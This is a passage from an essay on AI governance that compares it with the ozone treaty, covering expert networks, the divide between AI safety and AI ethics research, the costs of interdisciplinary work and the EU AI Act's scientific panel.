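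Chemists also help to detect cheating. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues showed in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11 had risen since 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there tightened enforcement. Detection does not always lead to action. At the November 2026 meeting, the scientific and technical panels presented a gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas. Governments asked for more analysis and encouraged one another to share data voluntarily.

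### Why ozone was easier than AI

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. Frontier AI is similarly concentrated. But a refrigerator company that wanted more CFCs had to buy more from a factory, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can copy them.

The availability of substitutes is a greater difference between CFCs and AI. DuPont endorsed international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. It expected to sell the replacements, probably at a higher price. A frontier developer that had to stop training would have nothing comparable to sell. An older or smaller model would do for many tasks, but customers who pay for the best model want the abilities that a limit would restrict.

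Governments protecting the ozone layer also had a target they could measure. Anyone with the right instruments can check the chlorine in the atmosphere without relying on government reports. No instrument measures the risk that people will lose control of an AI system, and compute thresholds become less reliable indicators of capability as training methods improve. AI negotiators could copy the panels and the adjustment procedure fairly easily, but the procedure would be of little use without an equivalent of the ozone-depleting potential, which would be much harder to find.

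### Experts who share an explanation

The political scientist Peter Haas used the ozone treaty as evidence for a broader theory of how experts influence governments. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), he describes an epistemic community as a network of professionals, possibly from several disciplines, who have recognised expertise and share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act, such as protecting people from skin cancer;
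- causal beliefs, such as that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone;
- standards for judging whether evidence is valid;
- a common policy project, such as limiting CFCs.

Governments that face a problem they do not understand turn to such a network for advice. Its members also take posts in ministries and international organisations. Officials in different countries then hear the same explanation and proposal, which helps states with different interests agree on one policy.

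AI experts have the posts and the access, but it is less clear that they share causal beliefs. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Opinions may well have changed since, particularly after the incidents of 2026, but researchers still have no experiment that could settle the matter as the Antarctic flights did for ozone.

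Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), doubts that agreement among scientists explains the Montreal Protocol. The evidence before the signing could be read in several ways, and she gives more weight to "knowledge brokers", who explained it to politicians and chose which parts to emphasise. If she is right, AI experts might need less agreement than Haas's theory requires, but they would need good brokers, and governments would have to check what the brokers left out.

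### AI safety and AI ethics

AI researchers who worry about harm have divided into two groups. AI safety researchers mostly study how to keep very capable systems under control, and AI ethics researchers mostly study bias, accountability and harm to people today. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two groups work together.

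Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. About 45% of these matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords and 9.5% both. They then mapped who had written papers with whom, leaving out authors with only one paper, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

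Roytburg and Miller's best-known figure is less informative. They found that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. This is weak evidence that the two fields depend unusually on a few people to connect them, because a few prolific authors connect almost any research network. When Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Their count of shorter chains is better evidence of separation. Chains of up to five steps connected only 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers with each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

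Even so, the two groups overlap. Just over half of the 4,564 authors in the network matched keywords from both fields. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and found a great deal of work on practical problems with current systems, which also concern ethicists. The conference data also leave out most law journals and government reports, where people who write rules are more likely to come across each other's work.

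Roytburg and Miller argue that the split carries over into policy, with international reports on AI safety largely neglecting bias. Their claim is too strong for the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which has a section on bias. It is more plausible for technical standards, because a committee of safety engineers might never invite anyone who studies discrimination.

### What researchers pay for crossing fields

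Researchers have good reasons to hesitate before working across disciplines. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) examined 18,476 grant proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council over five years. Applicants had to list their fields and give each a percentage. A proposal scored higher for interdisciplinarity if its fields were far apart and had similar shares, so physics with history would score higher than ecology with zoology. Proposals with higher scores were less likely to be funded, even after allowing for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of university. The data could not show whether reviewers were biased or the proposals were weaker.

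Other studies looked at what happens over a career:

- Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2017), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, followed almost 900 scientists at American research centres and their 32,000 articles. Those who combined more distant fields published fewer papers but received more citations.
- Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better long-term funding performance*, studied 44,419 British grants from 2006 to 2018. They matched researchers who had won grants across disciplines with similar specialists. The interdisciplinary researchers had less impact at first, but eventually won more grants and more money.
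- Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, used 128,950 manuscripts that scientists had submitted to 62 journals. Papers that drew on literature from several fields were slightly more likely to be accepted, and papers whose topic straddled fields slightly less likely. Each difference was about one percentage point for a typical increase.

The Australian and British results are compatible. Bromham and colleagues counted failed proposals, while Sun and colleagues studied people who had already won a grant, so the British data omit researchers who gave up early. Together, the studies suggest that researchers who combine disciplines face a large disadvantage at first but benefit if they persist. They offer little evidence on whether joint work makes better law, because a paper can collect hundreds of citations without influencing any regulator.

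An AI institute that judges its staff by papers per year will push them back towards their own fields. It could instead give a lawyer and a computer scientist five-year contracts and judge them on whether regulators can use the tests they write.

### Two attempts in AI governance

Meetings between disciplines often get little time. At a dialogue that Zhong and colleagues organised at the UN Science Summit, a lawyer, an NGO representative and a computer researcher each spoke for 20 minutes. The three then held a 30-minute discussion. Two researchers independently coded the transcripts and found 15 sub-themes in the lawyer's talk, 14 in the NGO representative's and 11 in the computer researcher's. They grouped these into three themes per speaker and looked for common ground.

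They arrived at four principles: dynamism, experimentation, inclusivity and "paradoxical governance", meaning the management of conflicting aims. But the speakers meant different things by them. For the lawyer, dynamism meant flexible legal structures. For the NGO representative, it meant continual adjustment to reduce global inequality, and for the computer researcher, systems that change in response to users' complaints. These may be complementary, as Zhong and colleagues assume, but a regulator who had to make a rule more "dynamic" would still not know which of the three meanings to follow.

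The sample is small, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge, and two of the three speakers may have helped to interpret their own talks. The team thanks the NGO speaker, Nandini Chami, as a guest, but its own members include a law professor and a specialist in how people use computers. Nobody has yet tested their five-phase plan, which builds on the four principles, so the paper is mainly valuable as a record of how three experts from different fields understood the same words.

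The EU took a more formal route. The AI Act sets up a scientific panel of independent experts, which can have up to 60 members under the Commission's rules of March 2025. The panel advises the Commission's AI Office on general-purpose models, helps to develop evaluation methods and can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU. The alert must state the facts and the reasons. The panel cannot restrict a model itself, but officials have to address its written argument when the Commission decides what to do.

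The Act requires panel members to have scientific or technical expertise in AI, but does not require any of them to know law, economics or social science. Industry and civil society groups have a separate advisory forum. This division works for questions such as whether a model can help write malicious software. But the Act's definition of systemic risk also includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and a panel of machine-learning experts is poorly placed to judge either. The Commission could fix this without changing the Act by choosing some members who have studied both AI and its social effects.

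The panel's members must also be independent of AI developers, whereas the ozone treaty's technology panel relied on people from industry. The EU's choice avoids the conflict of interest that critics see in the UN Scientific Panel, but it means the Commission must learn about unreleased models mainly through its legal power to demand information.

### Working methods, and the objections to them

A shared definition takes fewer resources than the other methods and is a good answer to the complaint that interdisciplinary work is vague. For example, lawyers and engineers who have to define a "serious AI incident" could draft a definition together, then separately classify the same 20 past cases. If they agree on 18, an inspector can probably use the definition. If they agree on 12, they have done barely better than tossing coins, which would give agreement on about ten. They can then discuss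 the eight disputed cases, rewrite the definition and test it on new ones. Zhong and colleagues' four principles would probably fail such a test, and the ozone-depleting potential would pass.

Joint drafting takes longer. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had 13 chairs and vice-chairs, among them computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, and nearly 1,000 participants. They began on 30 September 2024 and published the final version on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the deadline in the AI Act. Critics could reasonably blame the delay on involving so many people. But the participants disagreed about interests as well as concepts, and copyright holders and AI developers would have disagreed even if everyone involved had been a lawyer.

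Governments often cause more delay than the mix of disciplines does. In October 2026 they failed for the sixth time to agree on a timetable for the IPCC's next reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). The ozone treaty's scientific assessments are also slow. Scientists circulated a discussion paper for the 2026 assessment in 2024, and their timetable runs to 31 December 2026. But negotiators do not rely on that report alone. The technology and economics panel advises them between assessments, as it did on costs and substitutes in July 2026, according to *Earth Negotiations Bulletin* (2026). An AI body could likewise agree on definitions and test methods in advance, so that it would only have to assess the new facts in an emergency.

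Staff who know two fields can spot problems that specialists miss. Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN Environment Programme during the ozone negotiations, was a microbiologist who became a skilled diplomat. Few such people exist, and the career evidence helps explain why. Roytburg and Miller suggest conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both sides. They also propose joint tests, in which a model has to resist jailbreaks and treat different groups fairly at the same time. These tests would reveal when a developer had fixed one problem by making the other worse.

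A generalist may miss an error that a specialist would catch. This is a serious risk if institutions hire generalists in place of specialists. The ozone panels avoided it by keeping their specialists. Atmospheric chemists still check the chemistry, and committees on particular uses, such as foams, check the engineering. Generalists are most useful between groups of specialists, where they can ask why a lawyer and an engineer are using the same word differently.

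Every added discipline also makes coordination harder. Experts from n fields may have to settle misunderstandings between n(n − 1)/2 pairs of fields, which is six pairs for four fields and 28 for eight. Organisers should invite experts from a discipline only if their answer could change the rule. In November 2026, even the ozone treaty's parties reduced two technical committees' reporting to once every two years, subject to need, and cut back some in-person meetings.
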